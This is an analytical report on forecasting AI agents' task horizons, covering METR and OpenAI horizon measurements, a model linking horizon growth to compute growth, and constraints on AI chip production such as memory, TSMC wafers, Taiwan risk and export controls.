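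| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew at a normal pace for METR's chart, faster than the rate since 2019 and slower than the rate since 2023. The 80% horizon hardly moved, in line with Naam's finding. (It is a coincidence that the curve also gives 16 minutes, since his figure includes an upward adjustment.)

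The 80% row is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would more than double, to 36 minutes. Because the estimate can rise this much when performance gets worse, it is weak evidence about growth. Naam doesn't depend on this curve, because OpenAI's monthly charts cover more task lengths than the two used here.

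Naam's result is compatible with the growth in the 50% horizon. Agents may be getting better at hard tasks while still failing a steady share of easy ones, because the request was unclear or a tool broke. These failures lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If one request in five fails whatever its length, the success rate can never exceed 80%, however good the model is. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, so his growth rate depends on how well it does so in each month. He says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much.

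The mix of tasks is a problem for both readings. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Its September post reports that researchers increasingly hand over longer and higher-level work, which would hide some progress if tasks of the same estimated length also became harder. But researchers also learn which requests tend to work, which would raise the success rate even if the models did not improve.

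On balance, the OpenAI figures are much clearer evidence that the horizon is short than that it is growing slowly. Even without slow growth, the short horizon delays the forecast considerably. A work-month of 167 hours is 6.2 doublings from the October 2026 horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. If the horizon doubles every five months, agents would reach a work-month in spring 2029, about two years later than in the faster benchmark extrapolations. At 80% success, the horizon is only 16 minutes, so reaching 167 hours would take 9.3 doublings. Agents would get there in the second half of 2030 if the 80% horizon also starts doubling every five months, and around 2041 if it keeps doubling every 19 months.

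### Work that needs judgement

A researcher may have to notice halfway through a month-long project that the question was wrong. METR's usual tasks don't test this, and neither do most of the tasks developers use to train models. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Automatic scoring makes a task convenient both for METR to measure and for developers to train on, which is a reason to expect faster progress on METR's tasks than on other work.

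In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported on tasks that call for more judgement. One asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evaluation designs had improved, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Counting only useful designs would have shown no change, so pass/fail scoring can hide progress on work like this until quite late. A move between two points on a rating scale doesn't give a doubling time either. Matt Putz, who worked on the study, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

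Another way to measure open-ended research is by its cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% of speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the hours had gone into ideas that didn't work.

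METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. Below it the AI system achieves more, and above it the person does. The six estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. A work-month at $150 an hour costs about $25,000, nearly eight times the highest estimate. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the test used a single contest that people had already optimised for two years, so easy gains were hard to find. Even so, the result fits the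 description of research as work in which agents do well on small budgets but fall behind on larger ones.

OpenAI's records are also consistent with this. People there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' text in the September data.

### Large projects that agents have finished

The main reply to these objections is that agents have already completed large, real projects. The best-known example is the port of Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun is a working product with users who notice when it breaks, so Witkin's complaint about contrived exercises doesn't apply to it. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, also reported AI systems completing week-long programming tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,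 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish newer METR tasks that take a person about a work week.

These cases are good evidence that the longest tasks on METR's scale correspond to some real work. They also show that an agent with a success rate near 50% on a few hours of work can complete a project much longer than its horizon if good tests let it retry failed steps.

However, a port is about as close to a benchmark task as real work gets. The old program specifies almost everything the new one should do, the tests check the result, and a mistake does little harm beyond requiring another attempt. OpenAI's researchers mostly ask for things that don't yet exist, which may be why agents do so much worse for them. The port of Bun and Naam's 16 minutes can therefore both accurately describe AI systems in 2026.

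Companies can make more of their work resemble a port by writing the specification and the tests first. How much this helps depends on how long those take to write. If they take a person one week of a four-week project, even an agent that did the rest instantly would make the project only four times faster. For the payment software in METR's suite, the specification is 3,000 words long and people can write the code in about three working days. When a research project's goal changes along the way, nobody can write the specification until most of the work is done.

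## How far growth in task horizons depends on growth in compute

Task horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. If horizons depend on compute, a shortage of chips or electricity would delay the first time an AI completes a month-long task, even one as well specified as a software port. A shortage would matter much less if developers can get the same gains from better methods alone.

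In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence mathematically. They conclude that the growth rates of compute and task horizons are proportional, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. Their argument combines two observed trends with several assumptions about how AI research works, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

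### Deriving the proportional rule

The derivation starts from the premise that the horizon *h* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by an algorithmic factor *A*:

$$h = F(AC)$$

*F* can be any smooth function. If *A* and *C* grow at rates *g* with matching subscripts, the horizon grows at

$$g_h = \gamma\,(g_A + g_C)$$

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. These are continuous growth rates, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so fivefold growth a year is a rate of ln 5 ≈ 1.61. At this stage *γ* could still change from year to year.

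The next premise is about where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find them by running experiments, and that each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

$$g_A = k\,\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\delta}}$$

Here *E* is experiment compute, and *k*, *λ* and *δ* are constants. This is a standard economic model of research, with compute in the place where economists usually put researchers. When *E* grows faster than ideas get harder to find, algorithmic progress speeds up, which in turn makes ideas harder to find sooner. Progress settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

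$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\delta}\,g_E$$

Closing the gap takes months rather than years. If *λ* is 1 and experiment compute grows fivefold a year, any small gap halves in about five months.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments take up constant shares of a developer's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate *g* as the total. Substituting gives

$$g_h = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\delta}\right) g$$

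If the horizon and research compute have both historically grown at constant rates, *γ* must have been constant too. That is only possible if *F* is a power law, with *h* proportional to *AC* raised to the power *γ*. As long as that power law holds, horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth.

To compare past growth in compute and task horizons, they used OpenAI, the company with the most data on both. They estimated its spending on training and experiments from tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, then converted dollars into arithmetic operations, partly by guessing which processors OpenAI used and what they cost. From 2018 to 2025, compute and task horizons both grew roughly exponentially, at nearly the same rate.

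The claim that growth in compute drives growth in task horizons comes from the equations. The chart's two straight lines don't establish it, because OpenAI's staff has also been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and a theory in which staff drove progress could fit the same chart.

### What slower compute growth does to the doubling time

Doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so the proportional rule converts directly into months:

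$$D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\ln(\text{old yearly growth factor of compute})}{\ln(\text{new yearly growth factor of compute})}$$

If horizons double every 7 months while compute grows fivefold a year, and compute growth then falls to 2.5-fold, the new doubling time would be 7 × ln(5) / ln(2.5), or about 12 months. This is slightly less than a halving of the growth rate, which would mean compute growth of about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five) and a doubling time of 14 months.

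| Compute growth per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 16 hours to a work-month |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7 months | 24 months |
| 3-fold | 10 months | 35 months |
| 2.5-fold | 12 months | 42 months |
| 1.5-fold | 28 months | 94 months |

If compute stopped growing, task horizons would still get longer, because a constant amount of experiment compute keeps producing new ideas. But each doubling would take longer than the one before.

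If task horizons are doubling every 4 months, the same rule implies that the fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold would lengthen the doubling time to 7 months, returning horizons to METR's original trend.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Researchers can test the power law without waiting for a compute shortage. If it holds, a chart of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for models built with the same methods, and its slope *γ* should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes.

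They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. Only the Llama models were also run on METR's own tasks, and less carefully than in METR's usual evaluations. This gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They fitted one slope to all the points but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels.

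The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. To correct for this, the team replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some levelling off remained.

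At the fitted slope of about 0.454, doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute, and going from 16 hours to a work-month takes about 175 times as much. The slope also agrees fairly well with OpenAI's history. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put *λ*/*δ* at about 0.95, so horizons should grow at about 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 89% of the rate of compute. On OpenAI's chart, the two rates were nearly equal.

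The constant-risk model of long tasks also explains why the relation between horizon and compute might be a power law. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each step carries a risk *ε* of a fatal mistake, and the longest task an AI system can finish with probability *q* has about −ln(*q*)/*ε* steps. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% per step therefore doubles the 50% horizon, from about 69 steps to about 138. Error rates typically fall as a power of training compute, so the horizon should rise as a power of it.

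This argument predicts the shape of the curve better than its steepness. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate, which doubles the horizon, takes roughly 90 times the training compute under a widely used scaling law, whereas the Llama and Qwen slope implies 4.6 times. Part of the difference might arise because agents can notice and repair their own mistakes, so a wrong step no longer ruins the task.

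Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two model families decisive. Both date from 2024, before developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning, and their largest models are far weaker than the systems that might reach a one-month horizon. The test also covers only the link from training compute to horizon. Any other theory with a constant *γ* would also pass, including one in which algorithmic progress does not depend on experiment compute.

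### The projection from OpenAI's 2025 plans

One reason to expect compute growth to slow is that larger investments take longer to become usable compute. Epoch AI estimates that buying up to $1 billion of processors takes about half a year, while building a new $300 billion chip factory takes four to five years. Whitfill and colleagues based their scenario on OpenAI's internal forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which the technology publication The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate.

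In this scenario, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and much more slowly after that. AI systems reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the plain trend. The delay is seven years for one-month tasks at 80% success and two years for one-week tasks at 50% success.

A slowdown delays longer tasks more because more of the doublings needed to reach them are still to come when it starts. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 12 months, a milestone that was one year away arrives about nine months late, and one that was three years away arrives more than two years late.

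Requiring higher reliability has the same effect. Because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, they reach any given length 2 to 2.6 doublings later, or 14 to 18 months at the old rate. The slowdown in the projection adds another three years to that gap, so each doubling must take about 21 months, three times as long as before. OpenAI's 2025 plans therefore implied a much sharper slowdown than the fall from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth.

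These dates assume that *γ* stays constant. Since the test showed some levelling off, Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which *γ* falls as compute grows. Its R² was 0.972, although a more flexible curve nearly always fits a little better. With this curve, even one-week tasks arrive seven years late, because each doubling of the task horizon needs more compute than the last. If returns to compute are falling, the main projection understates the delay.

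The projection applies the rule to a plausible spending path, but its accuracy depends on plans that are more than a year old. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and they released a web tool that projects task horizons for any other compute path.

### Research labour and AI researchers

These equations do not include researchers. If better algorithms come partly from researchers' ideas, progress could continue while experiment compute stagnates. Whitfill and colleagues reply that a slowdown in investment would probably reduce hiring as well as chip purchases, in which case the result would hardly change.

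They also consider the case where only compute growth slows. They add labour to the research equation, giving it two-thirds of the weight, with staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example above, the doubling time would be 11 months instead of 12.

The effect is this small partly because training compute still acts directly on the horizon. Its size also depends on how easily researchers can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is above one, a developer short of compute can make up for it with more research labour. When it is below one, extra researchers soon achieve little without more compute to test their ideas. The form that Whitfill and colleagues chose for the added equation fixes the elasticity at exactly one.

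Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, so the amount of compute per employee should show how readily the companies substituted compute for labour. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that the two are good substitutes.

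But experiments also need more compute as the best models grow, because researchers may have to test new methods at close to full scale. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

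The data can't settle which estimate is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the frontier-experiments estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed much over time. An elasticity near zero supports leaving labour out, but one of 2.58 would make the 45% figure too high, especially if AI systems could supply large amounts of research labour.

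Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their equations exclude that kind of research feedback by assumption, and they limit their forecasts to the period before AI labour can drive progress on its own. Conversely, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems taking over research from people but leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute.

There is some evidence that agents can already substitute for compute. In its survey, OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would trade for three months of coding agents, and the median answer was 30%. That is a large share, but a preference over three months doesn't show that agents could make up for years of slower compute growth.

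Horizon growth would slow less if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year. If that rate continued while compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, growth in effective compute would fall from 17.5-fold to 8.75-fold a year. The doubling time for horizons would then rise from 7 months to about 9, instead of 12. Even with no growth in compute, horizons would double about every 16 months.

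The figure of 3.5 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. At the top of that range, algorithms would account for most of the growth in effective compute, so a compute shortage would matter little unless progress in algorithms also depends on experiments that need compute.

### Inference compute and changing shares

Whitfill and colleagues also leave out inference compute. They count only the compute used for training and experiments, but newer models use far more compute when they run because they reason at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that developers scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning models within the same few months. If longer reasoning lengthened horizons, some of the gains that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to research compute came from inference compute.

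If training compute ran short, extra inference compute would probably be a poor replacement. Fogelson and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord that found sharply diminishing returns to inference compute on METR's horizon measure. Running models also uses many of the same processors as training them, so a chip shortage would limit both.

The rule also depends on training and experiments keeping constant shares of compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues show that small shifts in these shares cause only small errors. But a developer short of chips could deliberately make a large shift. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of research compute. Raising that share to half would multiply training compute by five and, at a slope of 0.454, double the horizon. The gain would come only once, and the shift would cut experiment compute by almost half,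 which would slow later algorithmic progress.

Another simplification makes the rule understate how much a compute shortage would slow progress. The equations treat a better algorithm as worth the same multiple of compute at any scale. Fogelson and colleagues point to research suggesting that many algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale. If so, a developer whose compute grows slowly also gains less from each new method.

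### What faster growth since 2025 changes

Whitfill and colleagues fitted their equations to a doubling time of seven months. METR noted in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the 2025 horizon paper. That is a doubling every three and a half months. With a seven-month doubling time, they would have grown about 2.4-fold.

This makes the projected delays much shorter, because fewer doublings remain for a slowdown to affect. The table below starts from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. It applies the slowdown implied by OpenAI's 2025 plans, with each doubling taking three times as long from January 2028.

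| Doubling time until 2028 | Success rate | One-month tasks, no slowdown | One-month tasks, with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 50% | Spring 2028 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | 80% | June 2029 | March 2032 |
| 4 months | 50% | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| 4 months | 80% | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |

At the old rate, the four-year delay at 50% success shrinks to about five months, and the seven-year delay at 80% success shrinks to less than three years. If the task horizon doubles every four months, it reaches one work-month before the slowdown or within weeks of its start. The 2033 forecast is therefore out of date for METR's benchmark, even if compute grows as OpenAI planned in 2025.

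A compute shortage could still cause a long delay in real work, where horizons are shorter. If the trend in OpenAI's records of its researchers' requests continues, agents would reach a horizon of one work-month in spring 2029. The same slowdown, starting in January 2028, would delay that until around the start of 2032.

The acceleration is a bigger problem for the theory than for the forecast dates, because constant growth was one of the theory's two stylised facts. Epoch AI found that growth in its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons by 40% that October. If growth in research compute did not speed up to match, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth was not constant, and the proportional rule failed the first time the growth rate changed.

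Part of the acceleration may still fit the rule that horizons follow compute. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in early 2026 could reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that developers can't sustain. The boost from reinforcement learning could also be temporary, and once it ended, horizons would go back to following compute from a higher level.

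Epoch AI's analysis only partly supports this explanation. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, as expected from a temporary boost, but afterwards they also improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth metric in the same analysis showed no acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is direct evidence against explaining everything by compute.

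The evidence for a direct effect of training compute holds up best, because the Llama and Qwen test compared models of different sizes built with the same methods, so a change in the pace of progress over time doesn't affect its result. The claim that algorithmic progress rises and falls with experiment compute is in much more doubt, and how much a compute shortage would slow progress now depends heavily on it. Starting from a four-month doubling time, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold would lengthen the doubling time to 7 months if algorithmic progress slows along with compute, but only to a little under 5 months if algorithmic progress continues at its recent rate.

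## How many AI chips can be made

Developers train and run AI models on AI chips, which are specialised processors, so compute can grow only as fast as manufacturers make more or better chips. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a data overview by the research group Epoch AI. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales included its new Rubin chips.

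Training compute for the largest language models has grown faster than this, about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers can outpace the chip supply for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips, training for longer, or doing less precise arithmetic, but all three have limits.

### The 2024 estimate and output since

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. Epoch AI estimated how much electricity, how many chips and how much data one developer could get by then, and calculated the largest training run that each would allow. It also calculated a fourth limit, set by latency, the delays within the computation.

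| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power, on a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, spread across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI based its chip estimate on the world's output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into processors. It expected factories to produce 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030, with about 20% going to AI chips. It then assumed that one developer would own 10 to 40% of those chips, use about 80% of its share for training, and run them for two to nine months. In the median case, the developer trains on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip used as the standard unit. That is enough for 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

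Estimates of the data ceiling vary widely because nobody knows how much of the available material is useful. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, about 30 times as much as the largest known training sets of 2024. With 30 times the data, a developer could efficiently train a model 30 times larger, which would take 900 times the compute. Images and video might roughly double the stock of data. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which AI models generate, though it thought this could raise the ceiling substantially.

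Latency matters because a model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Making batches larger means fewer batches are needed, but beyond a certain size it makes training less efficient.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit on going further, followed by chips. Its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, still described the trends as feasible but listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might break.

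Chip production has so far kept up with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which was based on growth of 30 to 100% a year. One indicator is the capacity for advanced packaging, the factory step that joins processor and memory into one chip. By Epoch AI's later figures, this capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Using the midpoints, it grew by about 160% in the first year and 87% in the second.

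The installed stock of AI chips is also on course to roughly match the 2024 estimate. It passed 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 590 million at the start of 2030. A developer that owned a fifth of those chips and used 80% of its share for training would be training on about 94 million, close to the estimate's median of 100 million. The estimate therefore holds only if growth continues at its recent rate for another four years.

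### From wafer to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but don't make them. Nearly all the processors come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories are mostly in Taiwan. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Much of that time goes into the clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. The finished AI chips ship roughly 16 weeks after their processors leave the factory.

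Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. It takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it sharply reduces the supply for phones and computers. New memory factories also take years to build.

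TSMC then packages the processor and memory together about eight weeks before shipment. Packaging capacity, which grew nearly fivefold in two years, is easier to expand than wafer production. Nvidia is also paying other companies to expand their packaging capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports a deal of almost $3 billion with Amkor and billions more for its competitor SPIL.

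Contract manufacturers quickly assemble the finished chips into servers. Nvidia's largest customers took about a month to bring its new Vera Rubin systems into production, half as long as for the previous generation. But servers also need ordinary memory, storage and general-purpose processors, and the boom has made these scarce too. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and Meta said it would keep older data centres running for longer because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough.

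### The tightest steps in late 2026

The main constraints on AI chip production have changed since 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Packaging and memory were clearly the constraints. In May 2026, CNAS identified memory and processor wafers as the tightest constraints, and quoted the analysis firm SemiAnalysis describing packaging as "tight but easing".

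AI chips had used only about 12% of wafers, but wafers could still run short because the newest AI chips, including Vera Rubin, all need TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. Those lines also supply phone makers, and TSMC reserves capacity for reliable long-term customers such as Apple, even when they pay less. The lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above full capacity since late that year. The 12% figure also excludes the networking chips and general-purpose processors that AI data centres need.

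TSMC is adding 3-nanometre capacity, but little of it will arrive before mid-2027. On the company's October 2026 earnings call, which 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, transcribed in Chinese, chief executive C.C. Wei gave these dates for volume production:

| New 3-nanometre factory | Start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
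| Japan | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting older production lines to 3 nanometres and expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, the next generation, in 2027. Wei said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. In October he still described the gap as large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026).

The memory shortage will probably last longer. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said it "could continue until 2030", and Micron's chief executive expects supply to stay well below demand "for the foreseeable future". Repeated cycles of overbuilding have reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three, and CNAS argues that this history makes the survivors reluctant to expand. They cut investment in new factories in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. Memory density has also almost stopped improving,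 so making more memory now takes more factories. Meanwhile, every generation of AI chips uses more memory than the last.

Memory makers benefit from predicting a long shortage, since customers who believe them will sign long contracts at high prices. But Nvidia is spending as if it expects a long shortage too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to late October, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply.

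Memory is therefore the most likely limit on output in late 2026, followed closely by 3-nanometre wafers. Other shortages can still limit individual companies. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a lack of packaging.

### How fast a shortage reaches the installed stock

Chip output can keep growing quickly during a shortage if demand grows even faster. Nvidia's revenue rose 103% in the year to October 2026, and the company forecasts growth of about 75% for the financial year ending in January 2028. Computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), which is growth of about 32% a year. At that rate, Nvidia's output of computing power would grow about 2.3-fold in the forecast year, compared with 2.7-fold in the year to October 2026.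 Nvidia's planned price rises would lower the 2.3-fold figure somewhat, but the slowdown still looks mild.

Developers use all the chips already installed, so slower production takes time to affect them. But the delay is short because most of those chips' computing power is recent. At 2.5-fold growth a year, chips from the past 12 months provide 60% of the total, and chips from the past two years provide 84%.

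The table below shows how the stock would grow if production changed today. It assumes that the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year and that owners retire no chips.

| Production | Growth of stock in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Same number of chips each year, but better ones | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
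| Falls by half, then grows 2.5-fold a year again | 1.75-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Stops completely | 1.15-fold | None | None |

The second row shows a severe version of a slow limit, in which factories never increase the number of chips they make each year. The stock still grows because the performance of each chip rises about 1.6-fold a year, the average since 2015. If developers' compute follows the stock and horizons follow compute, a four-month doubling time for horizons would lengthen to 4.7 months in the first year and 6.6 months in the third.

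If that limit began in January 2027, the forecast for METR's benchmark tasks, which has horizons doubling every four months, would reach a work-month less than a month later. For requests from OpenAI's own researchers, where the trend reaches a work-month in spring 2029, the delay would be about a year.

### Taiwan, export controls and materials

A war or blockade that halted production in Taiwan would have a much larger effect. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. If its Taiwanese factories and packaging plants stopped together, the chips already packaged would sustain shipments for about eight weeks and add some 15% to the stock. If only wafer production stopped, packaging plants could spend about another eight weeks packaging the processors already made, which would bring the total increase to roughly 30%. After that, compute would almost stop growing.

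At first, factories outside Taiwan could replace only a small part of the lost production. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, the second will not start until the third quarter of 2027, and four more are planned. Replacing the Taiwanese factories would take at least two to four years.

Existing chips would keep working, and most are far from Taiwan, as 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Developers typically use a leading chip to train the largest models until 3.9 years after its release. They could replace old chips with much better ones during the period behind that figure, so they would probably keep chips longer if no new ones arrived. A halt would therefore freeze compute at its current level for years. Better algorithms would still lengthen task horizons, but on the long-run trend each doubling would take at least 16 months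 instead of 7.

Losing part of chip production would delay growth in the stock of AI chips rather than stop it. If half of production disappeared and the rest then grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would end up about nine months behind its old path and stay there.

Export controls can suddenly reduce the supply of chips to the country they target. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. Stockpiling can delay the effect. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the high-bandwidth memory supply went to buyers other than the main chip designers, which Epoch AI considers consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stocking up before new US controls. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had smuggled in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a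 third of its total compute.

Restrictions on China free up some supply for the leading American developers. When uncertainty over the rules stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin chips, for which it had orders from OpenAI and Google. But the gain is small. China has received about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including chips it made itself. If all of that had gone to the United States, American compute would be about 14% higher, less than two months of growth.

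Losing the supply of a machine or material could slow growth in chip production or halt existing production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If its deliveries stopped, existing factories could keep running, but new ones could not open, so growth would slow over a few years. If a necessary chemical or gas became unavailable, existing factories would stop once their stocks ran out. TSMC described a milder risk on its first-quarter 2026 earnings call, warning that conflict in the Middle East could raise chemical and gas prices, according to a summary from the brokerage Futu (2026). The company could not yet estimate the effect on its profits.

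### Ways around a shortage

The 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold already includes improvements in how much computation each chip does, so better chips would raise that growth only if they improved faster than before. Some of the past improvement came from moving AI computations from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones over the past decade. Each halving roughly doubled a chip's speed, but there is little room to go lower.

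Chips have recently improved faster at running agents than at raw arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on how fast chips can move data through memory and to one another, and newer chips are better at both. These improvements may also help training, because reinforcement learning requires models to attempt huge numbers of tasks. However, they rely partly on high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply.

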